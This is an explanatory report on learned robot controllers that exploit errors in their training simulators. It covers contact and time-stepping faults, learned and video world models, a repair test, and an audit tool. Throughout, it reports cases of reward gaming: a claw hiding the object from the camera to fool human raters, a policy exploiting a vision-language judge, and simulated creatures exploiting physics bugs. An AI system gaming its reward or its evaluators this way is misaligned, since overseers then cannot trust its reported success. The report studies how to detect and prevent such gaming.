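# Robot controllers that exploit errors in their training simulator: damage, unsafe motion and fragile sensing after transfer to real robots

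## What does it mean for a robot controller to exploit its simulator?

A robot controller is a program that sends commands to a robot's motors many times a second. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, but many controllers for walking, flying and grasping robots are now produced by machine learning. A computer tries out behaviour, scores it, and adjusts the controller until the scores are good. Most of these trials take place in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and its surroundings would move.

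No simulator models physics perfectly, and training can produce a controller that scores well by relying on one of the errors. Researchers call this exploiting the simulator. The error is absent on a real robot, so the behaviour stops working and may do damage. But controllers also fail on real robots for more ordinary reasons, and the two kinds of failure can look identical.

### How a controller learns

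ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), its controller sends a target angle to each of the twelve joints 50 times a second. The function that turns the robot's sensor readings into those targets is called the *policy*. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

A target angle does not move a leg by itself. Between the policy and the motor sits a joint-level controller, a short fixed rule that turns the target into torque, or turning force. The common rule is proportional-derivative control:

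$$\text{torque} = K_p \times (\text{target angle} - \text{actual angle}) - K_d \times \text{joint speed}$$

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) measured the spring term for a small four-legged research robot by resting one leg on a kitchen scale and pressing the joint down in steps of a tenth of a radian. The result for one of the robot's motors was about 18.6 newton-metres per radian. A target six degrees from the present angle therefore calls for roughly 1.9 newton-metres, and the motor can deliver at most 4.1. A policy can make the motor push harder by setting a target farther away, even one that the leg will never reach.

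The simulator advances time in small jumps called *physics steps*. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined robot benchmarks in which a step lasts two to four milliseconds. At each step, the simulator adds up the motor torques, gravity and the forces where bodies touch, and calculates where everything will be one step later. With two-millisecond steps, one ANYmal command spans ten steps.

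After each command the training program calculates a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. Lupu and colleagues used about the simplest one possible: how far the robot's body moved in the desired direction since the last command. *Reinforcement learning* is the trial-and-error procedure that uses this number. The policy issues commands, with some randomness so that it tries variations. The simulator returns the next state and the reward. The learning algorithm then changes the network so that commands with high reward in their wake become more likely, and the loop starts again. What it tries to raise is the expected *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting slightly less:

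$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. Training does not check how a reward was obtained, so it favours any behaviour that raises this number, including behaviour that exploits simulator errors.

Controllers like these are trained in simulation mostly because training takes so much robot time. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in their simulator, each on the equivalent of about 13 hours of robot time. A single physical robot would have to walk nonstop for more than three years to match that. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) points out that a real robot also needs a person nearby to reset it, watch the hardware and keep things safe. A graphics processor can run thousands of simulated copies at once. Training without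 a simulator is possible, and the same Open Ant also learned to walk from scratch on the hardware in about an hour, with people occasionally untangling its cables. But the Open Ant is small, sturdy and designed to survive random flailing, and few other robots could be trained this way.

This report often refers to two techniques for making simulated training carry over to real robots. *System identification* means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match, as with the kitchen scale. *Domain randomization* means training across many versions of the simulator with varied physical or visual settings, so that the policy cannot depend on any single version.

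### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between the simulated robot, sensors and surroundings and the real ones. It sorts the sources of this gap into four groups.

| Source of the gap | What simulators commonly get wrong | What the real robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Links that never bend, wrong values for friction or mass, simplified contact, no battery sag, wear or heat | Overshoot, slip or drop things |
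| Perception and sensing | Images without lens effects, tidy depth maps, noise that follows a simple bell curve | Miss objects or lose its way |
| Actuation and control | Motors that respond at once and exactly, no hidden filters in the motor's own electronics | Move late or jerkily, or become unstable at speed |
| System design | Perfect communication, no safety stops, rewards calculated from facts that no real sensor supplies | Freeze, or cope badly when a safety mechanism cuts in |

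The *performance gap* concerns one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|$$

Because the performance gap is an absolute value, a policy that does better on the robot than in simulation has one too. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) defines the "sim-to-real gap" as a difference in performance, using any metric as long as it is the same in simulation and reality, but other authors use that phrase for the difference between the simulated and real worlds themselves.

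The two gaps often don't shrink together. A simulator can become more accurate while the policies trained in it get worse, and Singh provides a clear example. He worked with a *learned* simulator, a neural network that predicts ANYmal D's next state, and used a separate physics model in place of the real robot. He made 18 copies of the network and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 became better than the original at predicting that model's behaviour, one step and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them fell over or otherwise failed, while policies trained in the less accurate original walked. The study used no hardware and covers one robot with one gait, so the numbers won't generalise.

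Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a simulator cannot copy reality perfectly and does not need to, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots without further training, while handling objects remains harder. Lupu and colleagues ran ten of their simulated policies on the real Open Ant robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that had been fastest in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the real robot.

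### Three causes of a failed transfer

A large performance gap shows that something went wrong without showing what. At least three different things could have.

In an *ordinary mismatch*, a simulator error makes the policy perform worse on the real robot, but the error never increased the policy's reward during training.

In a *simulator exploit*, the controller earns its reward from an error in the simulator. In early experiments with the Open Ant, some policies made the robot's feet jitter very fast, which moved it forward and scored highly in simulation but did not work on the hardware. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which the seekers got past barricades by riding on top of boxes. They could do this because the simulator let them push themselves along whether or not they touched the ground. *Sim2Real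 Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) describes navigation policies that took shortcuts by sliding along walls.

The remaining possibility is a *badly chosen reward*, which would mislead training even if the physics were perfect. Dharna and colleagues describe a robotic claw trained to grasp objects, with rewards based on people's judgments of video clips filmed from a single camera. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Better contact physics would not have prevented this. The researchers fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

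The right fix depends on which of these problems is present. Measuring the robot more carefully helps when the simulator doesn't match it, but doesn't correct a bad reward. Rewriting the reward may suppress one exploit but leave a faulty contact model that the next policy could exploit.

### The repair test

A simple working test for an exploit is to repair the suspected error in the simulator, run the same policy again without retraining, and see whether its score falls. Retraining first would produce a different policy, so the result would not show whether the original policy relied on the error.

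Three invented cases show how it goes. In each, a small four-legged robot is meant to cross a room.

A robot controller exploits its simulator when its score depends on a simulator error and collapses once the error is fixed. For example, a simulator might return a leg from its end stop faster than the leg arrived, so that every impact adds a little speed. The policy learns to slam the legs against their stops, which shoots the simulated robot forward. On the real robot, the same policy bangs the joints and the robot stays put. If the simulator's end stops are fixed and the same policy is run again, the simulated robot stays put too, and the score collapses.

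Now suppose the simulator's physics is accurate, but the reward counts distance travelled instead of progress across the room. The policy learns to trot in tight circles. It would score just as well in the most accurate simulator available and on the real robot, which would also trot in circles. The gap between simulated and real performance is close to zero, even though the robot doesn't do its job.

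Finally, suppose the simulated knee motors are a fifth weaker than the real ones. The policy compensates by commanding exaggerated target angles, so on the real robot the knees overshoot and it stumbles. If we correct the strength of the simulated motors, the same policy stumbles in simulation too, and its score falls as it did with the end stops. But the weak motors had not helped this policy, since they made walking harder.

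If the score holds up after a proper repair, the policy was not exploiting that error. If the score falls, the policy depended on the error, but the error may have been either a source of reward or just a wrong number that the policy had adapted to. One way to find out is to train a fresh policy in the repaired simulator. With full-strength knees, the fresh policy should walk at least as far as the old one did, which would show that the error had not raised the score. With repaired end stops, it will have to walk without exploiting them and will probably never reach the old score. The comparison is rough, since two training runs rarely produce quite the same result, and some cases will be borderline. For example, a simulator that leaves out motor delay doesn't directly add speed, but it makes fast, jerky gaits easier than they should be. Whether such a gait counts as an exploit depends on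 how much of its score a fresh policy fails to recover when trained with the delay included.

A repair can also mislead if it changes the task. Zhou and colleagues studied simulated tasks in which a robot places an object in a container. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes registered an overlap of about two centimetres between the object and the container's thin wall when the two were not touching, and then flung the object out at several metres per second. One remedy was to cap the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. When they left the cap on for whole runs, one policy's success rate on a basket task dropped from 90% to 50%, although only two of the 20 runs had contained a fault. The repair test alone would have suggested an exploit, but the cap had changed the task. When Zhou and colleagues instead corrected the faulty threshold in the collision detection, the same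 policy succeeded on that task in all 20 runs. As a control, they also ran it on 39 unrelated tasks, where it succeeded 719 times out of 780 with the correction and 721 times without, which is evidence that the correction had not changed those tasks.

Across all five container tasks, the correction raised the policy's successes from 89 in 100 to 98 in 100. The simulator error had therefore been lowering the policy's score, whereas an exploit would have raised it. But nineteen of the policy's recorded successes on these tasks contained an ejection, and when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same commands with the ejection slowed down, ten of them became failures. In some runs, apparently, the can flew out and landed back in the basket. Because a lucky bounce isn't learned behaviour, the test depends on the average score over many runs.

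Lupu and colleagues came close to the full test with their jittering robot. They adjusted the two settings that control the softness and damping of simulated contact, and made sure that rapid back-and-forth motor commands no longer made the robot slide along the floor. This is good evidence that the contact model had been producing the motion. However, they did not publish the jittering policy's score before and after the change, and they describe these experiments as unreported.

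Even a well-run test leaves some cases open, because the reward and the simulated world define the task together. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between a flawed reward and a flawed environment fuzzy, and hide-and-seek is again an example. In an early version the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The fault could lie in the endless floor or in a reward that gave no reason to stay nearby, and the researchers changed both. *Physical AI* uses yet another classification. It counts a simulated success check as part of the reality gap if the check accepts a part pushed to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Under the definitions used here, that check is a badly chosen reward.

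These borderline questions usually don't get addressed, because many published failures are reported with just a success rate in simulation, a lower one on the robot, and a plausible explanation for the difference. Zhou and colleagues observe that success rates record which attempts failed but not why, and *Physical AI* adds that telling the causes apart takes a log of what the policy commanded and what the robot then did. Without a repair and a second run, such a result establishes only a performance gap, which may have come from an exploit or equally from a wrong friction value.

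## Why does training find the errors that favour it?

Training keeps the policies that score well in the simulator. Every simulator scores some policies too high and others too low, and training is more likely to select those scored too high. This happens even when the simulator's scores are right on average.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

We can write the simulated return of a policy as its true return plus an error:

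$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_i) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi_i) + e_i$$

Suppose an engineer has 100 policies that would all earn exactly 50 on the real robot. The simulator adds an error to each score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. About two thirds of the simulated scores then fall between 40 and 60. But the engineer picks the policy with the highest score, which is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That policy scores about 75 in simulation and 50 on the robot, and the difference is entirely simulator error.

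A longer search makes this worse, but slowly. The best of 10 policies would score about 65 and the best of 10,000 about 88, though each would still have a true return of 50.

The example is extreme because all the policies are equally good, so their scores differ only because of error. If their true returns also varied, with a standard deviation of 10, the winner would score about 85, but its true return would be about 68. Choosing the top score would then find a good policy, but the score would overstate how good it is.

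The independence assumption matters a lot. If the simulator overrates all 100 policies by the same amount, the error doesn't affect which one wins. If the policies share three quarters of the error variance, the winner in the first example scores only about 62. Real candidates usually share much of their error, because they come from the same training program and often move in similar ways. The 25 points illustrate the effect and are not an estimate for any actual robot.

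Reinforcement learning also does something more directed than drawing policies at random. It repeatedly changes the policy in whichever direction raises the simulated return, and that direction is the sum of two slopes:

$$\nabla J_{\text{sim}} = \nabla J_{\text{real}} + \nabla e$$

The algorithm optimizes only the sum of the true return and the simulator's error, so it increases the error as readily as the true return. Early in training, most of the gain probably comes from the true return, because a robot that can't yet stand has a lot of room for real improvement. Once the gait is about as good as it can get, exploiting a simulator error may be the only way left to raise the score.

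Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*, and their definition does not need independent errors. They consider a whole population of simulators that differ in settings such as mass, friction or delay. An engineer draws n of these simulators and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The bias is the average score of the winning policy minus the best score that any policy could truly achieve across the population:

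$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ξ for one simulator's settings, and Ĵₙ for the average return over the n simulators drawn.

This is never negative. In any draw, the winner scores at least as high as the policy that is truly best across the whole population, because training could have chosen that policy too. Averaged over many draws, the truly best policy scores its true value, so the winner's average score can't be lower than that. It is higher whenever different draws favour different policies.

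When n is one, the formula describes an engineer who has built a single simulator and got some of the numbers wrong. Muratore and colleagues point out that the bias appears even if the numbers are correct on average, and that the resulting behaviour can damage a robot. They also show that the expected bias never increases as n increases, which is one argument for domain randomization. However, their result assumes that the real robot is drawn from the same population as the simulators. If every simulator leaves out battery sag, the formula does not include that error.

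### How small errors add up

The selection argument explains why errors tend to favour the winner, but not how large they can get. A standard result called the *simulation lemma* gives a limit. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits it to Kearns and Singh in 2002 (a different Singh from the one who audited the ANYmal simulator). If simulation and reality use the same reward, between zero and R_max per step, then for any policy

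$$\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The discount factor γ is the same as before. The number ε is the simulator's largest error in a single step, over all states and commands, measured by the *total variation distance*. For a given state and command, this distance is the most that any outcome's probability differs between the simulator and reality. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and one if no outcome can occur in both. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with a distance twice as large, and converting it gives the formula above.

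The formula comes from comparing a simulated and a real robot that start in the same state and follow the same policy. At each step, the chance that their states diverge is at most ε. In the worst case, one robot then collects the maximum reward at every later step and the other collects nothing, a difference of R_max / (1 − γ). Multiplying this difference by ε and summing over all steps, with later steps discounted, gives the bound. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears twice because the robots can diverge at many steps, and each divergence can affect the reward at many later steps.

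With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.001, the bound is 9.9 times R_max. The maximum possible return is 100 times R_max, so a per-step error of 0.001 can shift the return by about a tenth of its maximum.

At an ε of 0.01, the bound is already 99% of the maximum return, and beyond that it gives no useful information. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible version, which for the same discount factor gives 9.0% at an ε of 0.001 and about 50% at 0.01. The usual formula is close to the true worst case when errors are small but too pessimistic when they are large.

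The lemma gives no useful number for many robot simulators. A deterministic physics engine predicts a single next state. If the real robot ends up a micrometre away, the predicted and real outcomes don't overlap, so the total variation distance is one even though the error may be harmless. The lemma still shows how errors accumulate and which ones matter.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Engineers usually check a simulator by replaying recorded commands and comparing its predictions with what the robot did. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the reality gap this way, as an average difference over states and commands from the real system. This average can be tiny even when ε is large, because ε depends on the worst state and command, whether or not anyone recorded them.

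Suppose a simulator is perfect except in one kind of situation, say with a leg folded under the body, where its predictions are entirely wrong. The average error is 0.001 if this situation makes up one in a thousand recorded steps, and zero if it never occurs in the recording. But a policy that earns extra reward in this situation may learn to spend half its time there, and the average error over its steps would then be 0.5.

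Some versions of the lemma use an average instead of the worst case. *Reward-Free Curricula* averages over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) averages over those it visits under the true dynamics. Both averages depend on the policy being judged, so a recording made with another policy before training began cannot supply either one.

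A single bad prediction by the simulator may be enough for training to exploit. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that reaches the goal quickly in simulation but gets stuck when it does the same thing in the real world.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Learned simulators, often called *world models*, are a good test of this argument. A hand-written physics engine applies the same equations everywhere, even if some are wrong, but a neural network learns only from its training data, and its predictions can become arbitrary in situations the data does not cover.

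Training on predicted experience is a fairly old idea. *Physical AI* cites Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991), which used real experience to improve a model and the model's predictions to improve decisions. *LUCID* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, begins its history of world models in robotics with Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work. Later systems such as Dreamer trained policies on a world model's predictions, and DayDreamer applied this approach to physical robots.

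The Robotic World Model, which Li, Krause and Hutter published in 2025, applies it to walking. Singh audited this learned simulator for ANYmal D in November 2026. The network takes the robot's last 32 states and commands, predicts the next state, and continues from its own prediction. Policy training uses runs of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. A second network predicts foot contacts and whether the robot has fallen, so a fall happens during training only if this network predicts one.

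The original team released a 200-second recording of trotting on flat ground, with 10,000 time steps and no falls. Singh used most of it to train new copies of the simulator, which were accurate on the part he had held back. He then trained policies in three of these copies and tested each policy in 80 episodes.

All three policies fell in every episode. In the learned simulators, the same policies had fallen in at most 0.2% of 512 predicted episodes. When Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted it within a fifth of a second in at most 12% of cases. This makes sense, since the recording they learned from contained no falls.

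The policies had also moved far from the training data. Their predicted states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of the original team's own walking policy. A policy trained in the team's released simulator fell in only 10% of episodes, and its ratio was 1.9. Another reason is that the policies were trained to follow many speeds and turning rates that the recording did not contain. Only 12.8% of the movements requested in training were close to any of the 21 recorded ones.

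The 80 test episodes, like the rest of the audit, used the physics model in place of the real robot. Singh had built the model in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine, from the manufacturer's description. The recording was simulated too. To check the model, Singh ran the original team's policy in it, and that policy fell in only one of 80 episodes. The model therefore probably didn't cause the constant falls, but we can't tell from the audit how the failed policies would behave on hardware.

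Singh calls this model exploitation, and I think the evidence mostly supports that. A policy that would have fallen kept collecting reward because the simulator did not register the fall. The imagined returns are also consistent with this, at 3.79 to 5.13 for the three policies that always fell and 2.07 for the one trained in the released simulator. But this comparison may be unfair, since the released simulator subtracts a penalty from the reward when its predictions are uncertain and the three copies did not. Singh also did not add falls to the fall predictor and rerun the same policies, which would have been the full repair test. His copies learned from about 8,000 time steps, whereas the original team reports using 6 million.

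More data did not solve the problem in Singh's next experiment. He generated 6 million time steps in the physics model, including heavy noise and random motion, and trained a new simulator with the uncertainty penalty, which lowers the reward when five predictions of the next state disagree. Policies still failed to walk. One failed in a new way, by learning to end each episode at once because the penalties for walking exceeded the rewards. Its predicted episodes shrank from 228 steps to a single step over 2,000 updates. This failure reflects a badly chosen reward more than an exploit of the physics. Singh also found two mistakes in how he had trained this simulator, so the experiment is weak evidence against using more data.

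### Robot models trained on generated video

A *vision-language-action model* is a large model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bread in the toaster", into robot commands. Engineers usually start by training it to copy human demonstrations. In 2026, several groups then improved these models by reinforcement learning inside a learned video simulator. The model issues a short series of commands, the simulator generates the camera images that should follow, and the model uses those images to choose its next commands. Another network classifies the attempt as a success or failure from the generated images.

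*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the simulator generates a video of a successful grasp, but the same commands fail in reality. Researchers call this a hallucination. Errors grow over a long video because the simulator builds each new image on its own earlier ones. They also grow during training, as the policy starts to use commands that were rare in the simulator's data.

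Their training curves show the pattern expected from the selection argument. The success rate kept rising in the generated videos but lagged behind in the evaluation environment. That environment was evidently LIBERO, a set of conventional simulated manipulation tasks, although they label it "real". After they retrained the video simulator on new runs from the improved policy, the two curves moved closer together.

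Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, counted how often a high predicted score was misleading. For each of 384 starting situations in LIBERO, they took five short series of commands, including the existing training example. They generated a video for each series and picked the one whose video a reward model scored highest. The pick differed from the existing example in 310 cases, and in 219 of these (70.6%) it did worse than the example when executed.

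This result may only mean that the existing examples were hard to beat. Policies trained on the existing examples succeeded 73.25% of the time, compared with 72.25% for those trained on randomly chosen alternatives and 74.23% for those trained on the top-scoring picks. The average quality of the selected commands also rose a little, so the gains in the other 91 cases must have outweighed the losses. Some of the error came from the reward models rather than the video simulator. Even from recordings of what had really happened, reward models of the same design picked the best of the five only 51% of the time, compared with 33% from generated videos.

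#### Starting from real situations

One defence is to keep the generated videos short. Jiang and colleagues start some training runs from recorded moments just before the policy tends to fail, instead of from the beginning, so the simulator has fewer steps in which to drift. Without these starts, the average success rate on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, studied a longer task, in which a two-armed robot packs a phone into a box in four stages, taking about 700 control steps. When the simulator generated the whole task from the start, objects drifted or disappeared, and the simulator increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Its predictions stayed closer to reality when it started each stage from a recorded image.

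Training on whole generated tasks raised the real success rate from 30% to 50%, or to 55% with a separate reward for each stage. Starting equally often from each of the four stages raised it to 75%. But starting from each stage only as often as full runs reached it dropped success to 20%, mostly because the robot could no longer close the lid. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

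The same team found that success rates in the video simulator and on the real robot correlated at 0.97 across six combinations of task and policy. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be just as high if the simulator overestimated every success rate by the same amount. Six combinations is also a small sample, and a simulator that ranks existing policies well can still have errors that a policy trained in it could learn to exploit.

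#### Updating the simulator with the policy's own mistakes

Another defence is to collect new data from the policy as it changes. *VLAW* (2026) notes that video simulators tend to be too optimistic because their training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, like the ANYmal recording, which contained no falls. It therefore runs the policy on the real robot and adds both successes and failures to the data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) repeats this after each round of training, because an improved policy makes different mistakes.

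Jiang and colleagues tested whether it matters which policy the data comes from. They trained one video simulator on 1,500 runs of the original policy, and policies trained in it reached 75.8% on the two groups of LIBERO tasks. Adding 1,000 more runs of the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Both additions were the same size, so most of the benefit came from covering the situations that the improved policy gets into. We would expect this from the versions of the simulation lemma that average over a policy's own states.

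General accuracy still helps. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training in the least accurate video simulator improved success on one group of tasks by only 0.8%, while training in two more accurate simulators improved it by 13.8% and 33.4%. So Singh's result that better predictions went along with worse walking is not a general rule. To address such mismatches, *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) proposes adjusting a simulator to improve the real performance of the policies trained in it, instead of the accuracy of its predictions.

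#### Trusting suspicious predictions less

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to estimate how unreliable each piece of generated video is. They reduce the reward accordingly:

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

R is the original reward, H is the estimated unreliability between zero and one, and α sets the strength of the reduction. A policy therefore earns less reward for a success that appears only in a doubtful video. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. The team's version of the WoVR method, without the updates to the simulator, reached 60.9%. The best α differed between groups of tasks, and the team chose it separately for each, so the reported advantage may include a little selection bias.

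Kong and colleagues use a similar idea to decide which commands a policy should copy. They train an auditor on cases where a high predicted score led to a poor result, and replace a series of commands only if the new series has a large predicted advantage and the auditor rates its risk as low. These checks cut the share of accepted replacements that were worse than the original from 70.6% to 53.2%. Policies trained on the resulting data succeeded 76.25% of the time, two percentage points more than without the checks.

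#### What happened on real robots

The three methods that train policies inside a video simulator all improved success rates on hardware:

| Method | Robot and tasks | Trials per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Franka Panda arm, 3 tasks | 30 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | AgileX Piper arm, 3 tasks | 30 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | G1 robot, 2 tasks | 20 | 67.5% | 80.0% |
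| Zhou, Jiang and colleagues | ARX-5 arms, 6 tasks | 20 | 39.2% | 55.8% |

This kind of training still helps despite exploitation. Even WMPO, an earlier method without these defences, raised success to 64.5% on the Franka arm and 18.9% on the less precise Piper arm. Learned simulators can also outperform conventional ones. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that training in a video simulator beat training in a software simulator by up to a factor of two on one real-robot setup.

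A policy can also exploit the network that judges its success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut using only the judgments of a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The error was in the judgments rather than the predicted motion, so a better simulator would not have helped.

A run can also count as a success despite rough behaviour. Kong and colleagues tested their selection method on recordings from a real JAKA arm, and counted a run as clean only if it ended stably without collisions, contact with the wrong object or unnecessary recovery movements. Choosing by predicted reward alone gave 45 completed tasks out of 60, of which only 35 were clean. With the auditor, 47 were completed and 42 were clean. In one pair of recordings, the arm pushed a block across the target line both times,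 but in the run that the auditor rejected, it had also hit an obstacle.

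## Which errors in a physics engine can a policy use?

A conventional physics engine gets fewer situations wrong than a learned simulator, but it makes the same error every time the same situation occurs. A policy can learn to use such an error if its commands can create the situation and the result earns reward. Most documented cases involve either the time-stepping rule or the rules for contact between bodies.

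### Free energy from the time step

An engine calculates forces only at separate moments, so it needs some assumption about what happens in between. The simplest rule, *explicit Euler*, assumes that speed and force stay constant for the whole step. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with displacement x, speed v and natural frequency ω in radians per second. For a step of h seconds, the rule gives

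$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit of mass is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2\right)$$

If we put the new values into this expression, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + \omega^2 h^2\right) E_n$$

The simulated spring's energy grows by the same percentage at every step, wherever the spring is in its swing, whereas a real spring without friction would keep its energy constant.

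With a step of 0.01 seconds, a spring that oscillates at 20 radians per second, or about three times a second, has its energy multiplied by 1.04 at each step. After one second, it has about 50 times the energy it started with. At 2 radians per second, the factor is 1.0004, and the spring gains only 4% in the same time, so an engineer who checks the simulator with slow movements would probably not notice the error. Shortening the step to 0.005 seconds reduces the error, but the energy of the fast spring still grows by a factor of about seven every second.

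Karl Sims ran into this error in the 1990s, when he used simulated evolution to design swimming creatures made of connected blocks. His program scored each creature and bred the next generation from the best ones. Its physics used a simple Euler rule, which worked well for ordinary movement. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2020).

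The formula may explain why twitching worked, since the energy gain per step grows with the square of the frequency and a small part can swing much faster than a whole body. It can't be used to calculate how much energy the swimmers gained, because their joints weren't simple springs and the simulated water slowed them down. The creatures existed only in the simulator. Once the error was gone, evolution produced other ways of moving that were consistent with the laws of physics.

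Many current engines avoid this error by updating the speed first and then using the new speed to update the position. This method, called *semi-implicit Euler*, is the default in the robotics engine DART, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. The documentation of featherstone, a small physics library, recommends explicit Euler only for comparison and debugging, because that method gains energy over time. With semi-implicit Euler, the energy of our fast spring rises and falls by about a tenth around a fixed value but doesn't keep growing.

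This holds only while ω times h stays below two. Above that, the simulated motion grows without bound. At a step of 0.01 seconds the limit is 200 radians per second, which a one-kilogram foot reaches on a floor that compresses by a quarter of a millimetre under its weight. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, a guide to a biomechanics simulator, warns that both kinds of Euler rule are unstable for stiff systems like this.

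Fully implicit rules, which use the forces at the end of the step, wrongly remove energy. They divide the spring's energy by (1 + ω²h²) at each step, so the fast spring would have only about 2% of its energy left after a second. A policy can't gain energy from this error, but the false damping could make a shaky gait look steady. The Open Ant's simulator uses a partly implicit rule that MuJoCo's documentation recommends. Lupu and colleagues chose it to balance stability and speed.

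Long time steps can also cause errors in contact, as they did when Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots. Their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells in a robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps long. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed the cells back up, and this force let the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for setting the time step.

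### How engines remove an overlap

Simulated solid bodies often overlap for a moment, which real ones can't do. This is called *interpenetration*. A foot moving at two metres per second travels eight millimetres in a four-millisecond step, so it can be above the floor at one calculation and inside it at the next. The engine then has to push the bodies apart, and the speed it gives them depends on how quickly it does so.

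PhysX, the engine behind many robot simulators, can start to generate contact points before two shapes touch. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that it describes the gap as a distance, which becomes negative when the shapes overlap. PhysX then tries to remove the whole overlap within one step, up to a speed limit that the user can set. Zhou and colleagues found a typical reported overlap of 21.5 millimetres in 99 faulty contacts between a can and a basket. Removing it in one four-millisecond step requires a speed of

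$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s}$$

An object thrown straight up at that speed would rise about a metre and a half. The measured change in the can's speed was a little lower, at 4.36 metres per second.

MuJoCo treats contact as soft and pushes bodies apart over several steps. According to *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, this is justified because all real materials deform a little and designers usually make the contacting parts of robots soft. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, MuJoCo took about 39 milliseconds to remove overlaps like those in the basket. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap in that time would push the bodies apart at only 0.56 metres per second, about a tenth of the speed and a hundredth of the energy.

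Soft contact models have errors too. In MuJoCo's model, an object can start to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the surface. According to its documentation, such effects are "numerically small yet undesirable" but matter little for soft materials, where a sliding object would rise a bit anyway.

Limiting the speed at which overlapping bodies separate can make contacts less violent. *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, a page in the Unity game engine's manual, warns that very large limits can make collisions unstable, while limits that are too small may leave the bodies stuck inside each other. Stuck bodies matter especially in simulated assembly, where a policy can press a part into the wall of its socket.

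### What the SimuGuard audit found

SimuGuard is a program that Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026 to find contact faults in robot benchmarks. It attaches to a benchmark's evaluation script and records the motor commands, the motion of every object and all contacts at each physics step. Recording every step matters because a fault lasts only one step, which usually falls between two camera frames, so a video of a can flying out of a basket doesn't show what launched it.

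The program flags an object that suddenly speeds up just after touching something and then travels at least four centimetres. It discards cases that gravity explains, such as an object falling into a bin, and cases in which the robot used something else to push the object. A person then has to check the remaining cases.

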